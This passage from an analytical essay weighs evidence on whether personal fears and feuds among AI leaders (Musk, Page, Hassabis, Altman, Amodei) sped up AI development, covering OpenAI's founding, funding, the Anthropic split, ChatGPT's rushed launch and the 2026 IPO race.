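2. The fear moved them to act.
3. Without it, they would have acted later or done less.
4. What they did made the whole field move faster.

The claim fails if any of these is false. If each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

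Political scientists who study a single case often use process tracing, which means working out what evidence each step of an explanation should have left behind and then looking for it. In a hoop test, they look for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the claim were true. A claim that fails is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. In a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would hardly ever exist unless the claim were true. Finding it nearly proves the claim, but failing to find it means little, because people often don't leave such evidence.

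The table uses Bayes' rule to show the difference. The figures are invented, and the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance of the evidence if it is false | Claim's chance if the evidence turns up | Claim's chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

A founder's fear can explain decisions about OpenAI only if it came before them. Strong evidence that fear drove those decisions would be a private message from the time in which a founder wrote that he was starting or expanding OpenAI because of Hassabis or Page.

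### The bid for DeepMind and the quarrel with Page

Hassabis alerted Musk to the danger of AI. They met in 2012, and over lunch at SpaceX Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve humanity after a disaster on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of possible disasters. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor the company.

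Musk also told Page about DeepMind, and at the end of 2013 he heard that Google was planning to buy it. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry".

This is good evidence of personal fear, but of Page rather than Hassabis. Musk was trying to keep DeepMind away from Google while Hassabis was running DeepMind, so he cannot yet have thought Hassabis very dangerous. Musk would also have gained influence over DeepMind if the plan had worked. The quotation comes from a book published about ten years later.

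The bid failed, and Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) gives a commercial reason for the sale. In 2012 the Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, auctioned their services. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, but he decided that it could not compete for researchers with companies that rich. Large firms were already bidding against one another for AI talent three years before OpenAI existed.

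Metz and colleagues place the quarrel over "specieist" in July 2015, at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's Napa Valley. Musk and Page argued while some of the other guests listened. Page predicted that people would merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a specieist, which Musk later described as "the last straw".

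Isaacson clearly describes the same argument but dates it to Musk's birthday party in 2013. The 2015 date is probably right, because two of the guests spoke to the New York Times reporters and Musk testified that the exchange took place that year. Isaacson's order of events is also doubtful elsewhere. He puts the safety board's meeting at SpaceX before Musk's meeting with President Barack Obama in May 2015, but Metz and colleagues date the SpaceX meeting to 14 August. Musk and Page had discussed AI for years, so they may have argued about it at both parties.

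If the insult came in July 2015, it cannot have caused the decision to start OpenAI, because Altman had already proposed the laboratory on 25 May and Musk had agreed to a detailed plan on 24 June. Musk's testimony, taken literally, would then fail the hoop test.

Musk may have meant the insult as shorthand for a longer disagreement. That reading fits the timing, because he tried to keep DeepMind from Page about eighteen months before Altman's proposal. Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk* also includes an excerpt in which Musk tells a biographer he was losing sleep over the fear that Page might be building a fleet of robots capable of destroying mankind. The excerpt seems to come from Ashlee Vance's biography, published in May 2015.

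It is also unclear when the friendship ended. Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, Musk testified that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" after Musk recruited Sutskever that December. Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson's book, also treats the recruitment as the real break. The friendship could have cooled in July and ended in December, in which case the final break was a result of OpenAI's founding rather than a reason for it.

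### Altman's proposal and Musk's money

Musk also testified, The Decoder reported, that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, but the emails suggest otherwise. On 25 May 2015 Altman asked him whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In his plan, a nonprofit would own the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". In June Altman suggested beginning with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. He asked Musk to help govern the project and perhaps visit once a month.

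Altman's stated reason was that somebody was going to build AI and it would be better if Google did not do it first. That reason did not depend on who ran Google. But Altman was writing to Musk, a rich potential donor, and may have picked the argument most likely to appeal to him. According to Isaacson, Musk had been hosting dinners about how to counter Google. He had also urged Obama to regulate AI and concluded that Obama understood the risk but would not act. Musk was already looking for a way to counter Google when Altman offered him a plan.

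An email Musk wrote in November 2015 comes closest to proving that fear of DeepMind sped up the race. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reports that he wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He offered to spend less time on SpaceX and Tesla, writing that if he really believed this might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief".

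Musk wrote this privately at the time and gave his fear as the reason for what he was about to do, so it is very strong evidence that fear moved him to act. It is much weaker evidence that he feared a particular man, because he described AI as the threat and disliked DeepMind's approach.

Later accounts often treat Hassabis and Google as a single rival. Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, for example, states that Musk and Altman largely wanted to develop AGI before "Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis". But in 2015 Hassabis ran only one of Google's two AI laboratories, and Altman had not mentioned him when he proposed the project.

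Altman might have gone ahead without Musk, but he would have struggled to find the money. In October 2015 he told Musk that Bill Gates had not yet committed and that Zuckerberg probably would not give, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, nearly all of it from donations. Musk's financial adviser counted $31.4 million in gifts from him over the same two years, or about 68% of the total. The yearly figures do not match exactly, partly because some of the money went through another charity. But Musk gave a similar figure in late 2017, when he complained that he was providing 70% of the cash, according to notes by Brockman in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

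Without Musk, OpenAI would therefore probably have started later or stayed much smaller. The effect of his personal fear depends on what he would have done if he had still worried about AI but trusted Page. He had been content to invest in DeepMind and watch it while it was independent, and he might have gone on doing so if he had trusted its new owner. Personal distrust probably made Musk more willing to fund a competitor. There is no comparable evidence that it motivated Altman, who proposed the laboratory.

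### Pledges, pay and urgency

The first large increase in OpenAI's funding was mostly nominal. In October 2015 Altman had suggested starting with a $100 million commitment. On 22 November Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion instead, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. Page and Hassabis had no connection with Facebook, so Musk was comparing OpenAI with rich companies in general.

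The budget that followed was close to Altman's original figure. According to The Verge, Musk agreed in early 2016 to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman was to give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million, for a total of $105 million over the three years. The $1 billion pledge may have helped with recruiting, but OpenAI did not plan to spend anything close to that.

Competition with DeepMind had a more direct effect on pay. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015, Altman passed on a rumour that DeepMind would make counteroffers to everyone and asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Musk's message of congratulations went to eight people, so the rise probably cost about $1 million a year.

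The rumour clearly caused the pay rise, or at least determined its timing. But Altman was responding to recruiters, and he would have had the same reason to respond whichever company they worked for. Other companies were offering more than DeepMind. Brockman's list of salaries from February 2016 shows that DeepMind had offered one of OpenAI's researchers $250,000 a year in total. Facebook had verbally offered another about $1.25 million, and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

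That month Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, because of salaries in the field and "the speed at which you want to grow". Musk's fear may well explain his hurry, though it could not have changed salaries. He sent his most anxious messages about DeepMind in the same month, a few weeks after it announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. This is probably the best evidence that fear increased OpenAI's spending, though nobody can tell how much slower Musk would otherwise have wanted to grow.

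Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before he used DeepMind's progress as an argument against it. On 20 November 2015, before the laboratory existed, he told Altman that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, because paying people with a nonprofit salary and Y Combinator stock would confuse their incentives. By December 2016 he was worried that the nonprofit structure made the staff less urgent while DeepMind was "moving very fast".

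| Date | Decision or proposal | Reason given at the time | Person or firm? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Announce $1 billion instead of $100 million | Google's and Facebook's spending | Firms | The announcement, but hardly the budget |
| December 2015 | Raise founding salaries by $100,000 | Rumoured counteroffers from DeepMind | Firm | Pay rose within a day |
| February 2016 | Offer new recruits more | DeepMind's progress and "philosophy", and competitors' salaries | Firm, or possibly Hassabis | Musk approved higher offers |
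| February 2016 | Increase the budget | Market salaries and Musk's wish to grow quickly | Neither named | Donors planned to give $35 million a year |
| December 2016 | Reconsider nonprofit status | DeepMind's speed and low urgency at OpenAI | Firm | Nothing immediately |

Musk did not always act as though stopping DeepMind came first. In June 2017 he hired Karpathy away from OpenAI to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," he wrote, "but it had to be done". During the negotiations that August, he told his adviser to keep withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million to OpenAI. In October he told a Neuralink co-founder that he could recruit from OpenAI, and in February 2018 he planned to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

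These decisions probably slowed OpenAI down. The last is consistent with a fear of DeepMind, because by then Musk thought Tesla had a better chance of competing with it. But the earlier ones suggest that he sometimes put his other companies, or his wish for control, ahead of competing with DeepMind.

### Computing power and the 2019 restructuring

OpenAI might have needed far more money even if Hassabis had never worked in AI. In a memo of 12 July 2017, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever explained why:

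- Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers find it hard to keep the details in their heads. If it takes less time, they simply use a bigger model.
- The speed of the available computers therefore limits what researchers can discover, much as the size of a particle accelerator limits what physicists can discover.
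- Hardware for AI would probably become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years.
- OpenAI should expand from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. This would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 to $6 million to run for a year. The hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion.

None of this depends on who was running DeepMind. In the memo, Sutskever was thinking partly about a race, but the competitor he named was Google. He wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" and hoped to get exclusive access to chips designed by a start-up called Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead. A laboratory with no competitors would still have wanted faster computers, but it would have had no reason to keep others from using them.

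The timing also suggests that fear of Hassabis was not the main reason the race sped up. On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk told his colleagues that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman and Sutskever both testified to a connection between the win and the need for more capital. If fear of DeepMind had been the main reason, one would expect the trigger to be a success at DeepMind.

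The founders had already begun to discuss a for-profit company in July. That month, Musk sent his colleagues the article about China's plans for AI and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018, working on research and hardware, and later a government project.

In September, Sutskever and Brockman cited Musk's fear of Hassabis as a reason not to give Musk control. The negotiations then collapsed, and OpenAI did not announce a for-profit arm for another eighteen months. This is the clearest case of the founders invoking a possible AGI dictator, and it delayed their fundraising.

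The delay may not have mattered much at first. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that "more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He was considering whether OpenAI could manage without Musk, so he had a reason to be optimistic. He and his colleagues still expected to need $10 billion eventually.

In January 2018 the founders considered raising the money by selling a digital currency to the public. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about unintended effects, Musk decided the sale would ruin OpenAI's credibility, and the founders dropped the idea. By March Altman was planning to offer investors a capped return. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested, apparently because they wanted access to the technology.

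Musk had left the board by then, which meant that OpenAI suddenly needed new funding, according to Metz and colleagues. Altman ran into Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at the company had been very sceptical of OpenAI's claims, O'Brien reports. But Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research.

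In their draft announcement of the capped-profit company, OpenAI's leaders cited the need for billions of dollars and did not mention DeepMind, but few companies would name a competitor in such an announcement. Altman was more open in private. In October 2020 he told Musk that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was still the best source. He was defending the Microsoft deal to someone who had worried about DeepMind for years, so he may have exaggerated DeepMind's importance. He knew the subject interested Musk, and had texted him just before the 2019 announcement that he had "some mild Demis updates to share".

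An undated note might show that someone else at OpenAI saw the contest in personal terms. In it, according to PC Gamer, Altman predicted that a competitor would never do much of interest. The writer mentioned "race dynamics vs Demis" and added "gotta get there first". But the attribution to Altman is doubtful, and the clipped style also resembles Brockman's journal. The writer also wrote that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad", which sounds more like ambition than fear. Until someone establishes who wrote the note and when, it is not good evidence of any particular founder's motives.

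The need for expensive computers and Google's lead explain OpenAI's 2019 restructuring well enough without personal fear. Musk, whose fear of Page and Hassabis is the best documented, had left a year earlier. He may have influenced the restructuring indirectly, because his doubts about OpenAI's chances against Google contributed to his departure, which made the need for Microsoft's money more urgent.

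### Neutrality and the Charter

Some of the founders tried to avoid a race, or at least wanted to look as though they did. Brockman told Musk in November 2015 that he wanted OpenAI to be neutral, which counts against the idea that all the founders saw it as a weapon against DeepMind. But Brockman also thought neutrality was the best way to make OpenAI a leading research institution, so it was partly a way to compete. Musk seems to have understood neutrality differently. In his reply he asked only that the announcement be less centred on Y Combinator, and then proposed the $1 billion pledge.

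On 31 January 2018, Brockman replied to Musk's warning that OpenAI was certain to fail. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" and should put more effort into safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that thinks this way has low enmity and will accept a rival's safe victory.

In the same email, Brockman proposed building special AI hardware and a massive data centre, and expanding the staff from about 40 at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He evidently saw no contradiction between rapid growth and avoiding a reckless race. OpenAI could in principle have grown quickly and still stopped to take precautions near the end, but its competitors would have seen the growth long before the precautions.

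In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter suggested this might apply when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Musk, who was no longer on the board, read a draft and replied, "Sounds fine." Someone determined to beat Hassabis no matter what would have been unlikely to publish such a promise without making an exception for DeepMind.

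The Charter's promise had two large loopholes, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values and whether it was careful enough. Seven months earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that they too worried Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. If they still believed this, they could have concluded that the promise did not apply to DeepMind. Personal distrust of Hassabis could therefore have restarted the race that the Charter was supposed to prevent.

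The promise also applied only once a competitor was about two years from AGI. Until then, OpenAI could hire, spend and publish as fast as it liked, and the Charter committed it to staying at the forefront of the technology. The promise is better evidence that the founders feared recklessness in the final stage of the race than that they were trying to slow the race in 2018.

### Whether OpenAI sped up the field

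No study has measured whether OpenAI made the field move faster in these years. OpenAI was small at first. By Karpathy's estimate, its revenue in 2016 was about 5% of what DeepMind was spending, and Google and Facebook also had AI researchers outside DeepMind.

OpenAI also hired many of its researchers from existing laboratories, which did not add to the total number working on AI. By Sutskever's own estimates from 2017, Google had more than a hundred times as many processors as OpenAI. If so, his departure from Google could even have slowed progress for a time.

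Still, a new laboratory can matter more than its size suggests if it tries something others neglect. OpenAI's leaders were willing to bet on very large systems, and they persuaded Microsoft to pay for them when most people at Microsoft were sceptical. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have found another way to compete with Google, but Scott's testimony suggests that it would have spent less on such systems, or spent the money later. OpenAI had therefore probably increased spending by 2019.

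It is much less certain that DeepMind or Google sped up in response. They tried hard to keep Sutskever, and DeepMind may have made counteroffers to others. But according to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force, and people seldom change their plans because of a competitor they do not take seriously. Neither the founding-era emails nor the reports of the trial show that Google raised its AI budget or brought forward a project because of OpenAI.

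| What must be true | Musk | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever |
|---|---|---|
| Feared Page or Hassabis personally | Yes: Page by 2013, Hassabis later | Uncertain, apart from the shared worry about Hassabis in September 2017 |
| Acted because of that fear | Probably, in funding OpenAI | Little evidence |
| Would otherwise have acted later or done less | Probably | Probably not, except that they relied on Musk's money |
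| Sped up the field by 2019 | Possibly, by helping OpenAI to start | Probably, by persuading Microsoft to invest |

The case that personal fear sped up the race is therefore strongest for OpenAI's entry, which depended on one rich man's willingness to pay for it, and weak for the much larger sums that followed. OpenAI's effect on its competitors became obvious only after it released ChatGPT in 2022, when Google hurried to release its own chatbot. By then Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

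## Did the feud between Altman and Amodei speed up the race after 2020?

The quarrel inside OpenAI became a competition between two laboratories when Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split has led to something like a race towards ever more powerful models. If so, the hostility between Altman and Amodei must have changed what their companies did. It could have caused Anthropic's founding, brought forward ChatGPT's release, or made the two companies move faster in later years than competitors on good terms would have.

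### Why Amodei left OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the split comes from two journalists. Roose interviewed more than 150 people for *The AGI Chronicles* and published an account in The Atlantic in September 2026, which 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises in Chinese. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal spoke to current and former employees of both companies for a March 2026 account, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Both accounts appeared while the companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so people on each side stood to gain if their own founder looked more trustworthy.

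The first serious quarrel was about strategy. In late 2017, Musk was withdrawing, OpenAI needed money, and its leaders discussed a plan known as "Countries". According to Hagey, an adviser Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate between AI companies and governments, and Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Roose writes that Brockman and Sutskever imagined an auction, because they expected governments to eventually take AGI from private companies and thought OpenAI might as well sell it to them first.

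Hagey reports that Amodei thought selling AGI to Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and that he considered resigning. In December 2017 he warned Brockman, Sutskever and other executives by email that the plan would intensify an arms race and damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The two sides may disagree because the plan changed over time. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, it began as an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and gradually turned into a contest in which they would pay for early access.

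Amodei would presumably have objected to selling AGI no matter who proposed it. His later complaints were more personal. In 2017 Musk had asked for a list of every employee's contributions, and 10% to 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. After Musk left the board, Altman and Amodei agreed that employees had lost faith in Brockman and Sutskever because of these dismissals. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither man would be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei later learned that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

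Amodei felt that Altman's two promises conflicted, although Altman could have kept both, since having the power to dismiss a leader is different from running the laboratory. VandeHei reports that "countless former colleagues" make the same complaint, that Altman tells different people different things.

Amodei began writing down occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. During private testing of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, he asked for the list of approved customers. He later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. In the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment, he wanted to protect the Charter's promise to help a safer project that was close to AGI. OpenAI would most likely have kept that promise by letting the other project acquire it, so Amodei insisted that Microsoft have no veto over an acquisition. Altman told him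 Microsoft would not agree. Amodei concluded that Altman had either given way to get the deal or never raised the matter, and had then lied about it.

Altman's explanation was plausible because few investors would put in $1 billion and let a competitor take over the company without their consent. Amodei's notes are also biased, because a list of only suspected deceptions will grow over time without showing how often Altman told the truth.

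Still, Amodei was not alone in distrusting Altman. Fortune (2025) reports that Sutskever did not want Altman to have "the finger on the button for AGI". OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI. Sutskever's agreement carries some weight because he did not belong to Amodei's faction and was one of the people Amodei had wanted to keep from power.

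The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman drew on about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that the investigation also quotes Amodei's judgment that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." But Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* notes that the magazine found no single "smoking gun" in more than 100 interviews, and that other insiders strongly defended Altman.

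The two men were also fighting over power and credit. Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project, although Altman lobbied to include him. Amodei was also angry that Altman and Brockman had arranged to meet former President Obama without telling him. When Altman promoted Amodei in 2019, Altman promised the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

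A few months later, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him. Daniela called that executive into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. By Hagey's account, Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

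### Would Amodei have stayed under another leader?

The conditions that Amodei set for staying give some idea of what he feared. Roose reports one of them and Hagey the other two.

| Condition | What it would have changed | Would he have needed it under a chief executive he trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team can veto new products | Limits whoever runs the company | Perhaps, because investors would still want products |
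| He reports to the board, not to Altman | Removes Altman's authority over him | Probably not |
| He does not work with Brockman | Removes one colleague | Yes, because he objected to Brockman |

The veto seems meant to address unsafe products, and the other two conditions to address distrust of particular men. Reporting directly to the board would also have given Amodei more power, so ambition could be another reason for that condition. According to Roose, Amodei expected Altman to refuse the veto and hoped to use the demand to force a compromise.

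Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay at OpenAI, which suggests that Altman still thought they could work together. In his last weeks there, Amodei wrote a memo distinguishing "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good companies", which do safety research and address AI's dangers. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. This was a real disagreement about what an AI laboratory should do. In *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？*, the journalist Karen Hao (ハオ, 2026) attributes Amodei's departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI.

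Personal distrust and disagreement over safety are hard to separate as explanations, because a dispute over policy matters more when people distrust whoever will carry it out. If Amodei had trusted Altman, he might have accepted a promise that OpenAI would release products carefully, but he didn't, so he wanted a veto. He probably thought he had to found a company because he distrusted Altman and Brockman, and the disagreement over safety shaped the kind of company he founded.

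In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic, which Amodei reportedly turned down. This came close to testing whether he would have stayed at OpenAI under a different leader, since the offer should have tempted him if Altman had been his only objection. But his refusal is weak evidence of what he would have done in 2020, because most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave and he by then had a company of his own.

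Even if Amodei would have left OpenAI without the feud, he might not have started a laboratory. In 2019 he considered moving to DeepMind, which would have strengthened Google instead of adding a competitor. The physicist Jared Kaplan, who worked with him at OpenAI, suggested founding a company with the colleagues who cared most about safety.

### What the departures did at first

At first, Anthropic did not seem likely to speed up the race. In 2021 Amodei planned a research laboratory of about 50 people. The split may even have slowed OpenAI for a while, because it lost some of the people who had built GPT-3. The two sides agreed that the departing group could recruit from OpenAI for a few weeks, and that neither would then hire from the other for a year. This temporarily prevented a bidding war like the one that had raised OpenAI's salaries in 2015.

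The departures also removed several of the people most likely to object to a hasty release. But Amodei had also advanced OpenAI's research. His 2017 paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, argued that models become more intelligent mainly by becoming larger, and it helped turn OpenAI towards language models. If he had stayed, OpenAI might have built GPT-4 sooner but released it later than it did.

### The order to build ChatGPT

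The best evidence that OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic sped up the race comes from the release of ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI learned in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track one. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters concludes that without the rivalry, the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

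Earlier reporting supports much of this. About two months after the launch, Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that an executive had told OpenAI's staff in mid-November to release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year preparing to release GPT-4. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, a summary of a longer article, also names rumours about Anthropic's chatbot as a cause.

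But the programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, took from the 2023 column that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by "other companies". Altman may have worried about several competitors, with Anthropic the most urgent. People who spoke to Reuters in 2026, after years of conflict between the two companies, could also have remembered the decision as more about Anthropic than it was.

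The order came suddenly and changed an existing plan, which fits the claim that Altman gave it because of Anthropic's chatbot but does not prove it. A message from November 2022 in which he gave that reason would be much stronger evidence, but none is public. The accounts may also rely on some of the same insiders.

Altman was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. But in March 2023 Anthropic said it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If Altman thought a release was imminent, he may have misjudged Anthropic's intentions. The statement makes Anthropic look good, however, and the company could have changed its plans by November 2022. OpenAI would also have taken a risk by assuming that a competitor would keep a finished product off the market indefinitely.

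OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic's chatbot existed, but Anthropic's restraint could not reassure them because they did not know about it and had no way to confirm that Anthropic would hold the chatbot back. This was a commercial form of the security dilemma. A private promise between the two companies might have prevented the rush if Altman had believed it.

### How much sooner ChatGPT appeared

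OpenAI could move in two weeks because it already had a model, GPT-3.5, and mainly needed to add a chat interface. It also expected little of ChatGPT, which its leaders called a "low-key research preview", according to Business Insider. An employee quoted by Willison (2023) recalled a betting pool on the number of first-week users in which the highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

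Some safety staff did not realise that the launch had happened. OpenAI may have taken less care because it was in a hurry, or a few people may have checked a familiar model and thought the launch too minor to announce. Nobody has published a comparison of the testing OpenAI did with what it would have done on a slower schedule.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Without the November order, the public might have got a chatbot from OpenAI around then. The table lists three possibilities, with guessed weights.

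| What OpenAI might have done instead | Delay | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Released a GPT-3.5 chatbot a few weeks later | 0.5 months | 30% |
| Released a chatbot together with GPT-4 | 3.5 months | 50% |
| Offered GPT-4 to developers first and the public a chatbot later in 2023 | 8 months | 20% |

The average delay is 0.15 + 1.75 + 1.6 = 3.5 months. With weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, it is about 2.5 months. The order therefore probably brought ChatGPT's release forward by a few months. Without the order, a delay of several years would have been very unlikely, because OpenAI had the technology and was already preparing a better model.

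The effect on the whole field was probably smaller than the effect on OpenAI. If OpenAI had waited, another company might have released a popular chatbot first. ChatGPT's success led Google to declare a "code red" and rush out its own chatbot, Bard, as Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* recounts. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and China's technology companies began building their own chatbots. A launch in March 2023 with the more capable GPT-4 could have provoked the same response or a stronger one.

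The feud was probably not needed to speed up the race, since Altman also reacted strongly to Google. In 2015 he raised salaries within a day of hearing a rumour about DeepMind's recruiting, though he had no history with Hassabis comparable to his history with Amodei. Fortune (2025) reports that in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, he declared a "Code Red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

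Altman does not seem to have reacted like this to every chatbot. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and the start-up Character.AI opened its service to the public that September. He had more reason to worry about Anthropic because its founders had led the work on GPT-3, and he knew from their years together how good they were. He would probably have given the same order about an equally capable team he liked.

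The split therefore affected ChatGPT mainly by creating a capable competitor. If personal distrust caused Anthropic's founding, that distrust indirectly helped cause the November order, even if Altman gave it for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Competing for customers and investors in 2026

By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers and investors, and their chief executives had made their quarrel public. Reuters describes the tension between them as the driving force of the technological revolution and says it influences how quickly AI tools appear and what features they have.

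Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic was "all-out war". He said that whenever either company releases something, people bet that the other will soon follow. He is in a good position to notice such a pattern, but when both companies release often, some releases will fall close together by chance. If OpenAI makes 12 notable releases a year on random dates, an Anthropic release has a 37% chance of falling within a week of one. With 24 releases a year, the chance is 60%.

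Even if the pattern is real, ordinary competition could explain it. A company with a nearly finished model has reason to announce it before customers switch to a competitor's. To show that the feud caused the pattern, one would need to find that OpenAI responds faster to a model from Anthropic than to an equally good one from Google. It would also help to know whether either company had shortened its safety tests to respond faster.

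The contest to list shares first is better documented. In May 2026, many advisers still expected OpenAI to take the first steps. Anthropic announced a confidential filing with regulators on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Such filings usually take much longer than a week to prepare, and OpenAI had told some investors that it aimed to list as early as September. Anthropic's announcement may therefore have affected when OpenAI announced its filing more than when it prepared it. Anthropic listed first, in November.

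Both companies had strong financial reasons to go public quickly. They wanted money from many of the same investors, and the first to list could influence how those investors valued the second. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, thought the first would also influence how AI companies report their finances. Reuters reported that the companies had a more personal motive too, as each hoped an early listing would establish its chief executive as the leading voice on AI.

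The companies also disagree about how to count revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon, and Amazon later receives $20 of it. Anthropic records $100 in revenue. OpenAI, which subtracts its payments to Microsoft from its own revenue, would record $80. OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, and that it is the "principal" in the sale while its cloud partners are distribution channels.

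Both sides had reason to argue about this even without a feud, because the difference could mislead an investor comparing the companies. OpenAI also had another reason. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, raised the matter in messages to employees, and two people told Reuters that the messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's rapid growth.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also pressed their bankers for information about the other company's plans, and some banks put barriers between the teams serving each client. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports that Anthropic kept its bankers off OpenAI work for six months. A company selling shares has good reason to protect its secrets from a direct competitor, whatever their founders think of each other.

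Investors also applied pressure. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, meeting major investors to calm their worries after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. A company with worried investors has reason to release better products quickly, even if its chief executive admires its rivals.

### What only the feud explains

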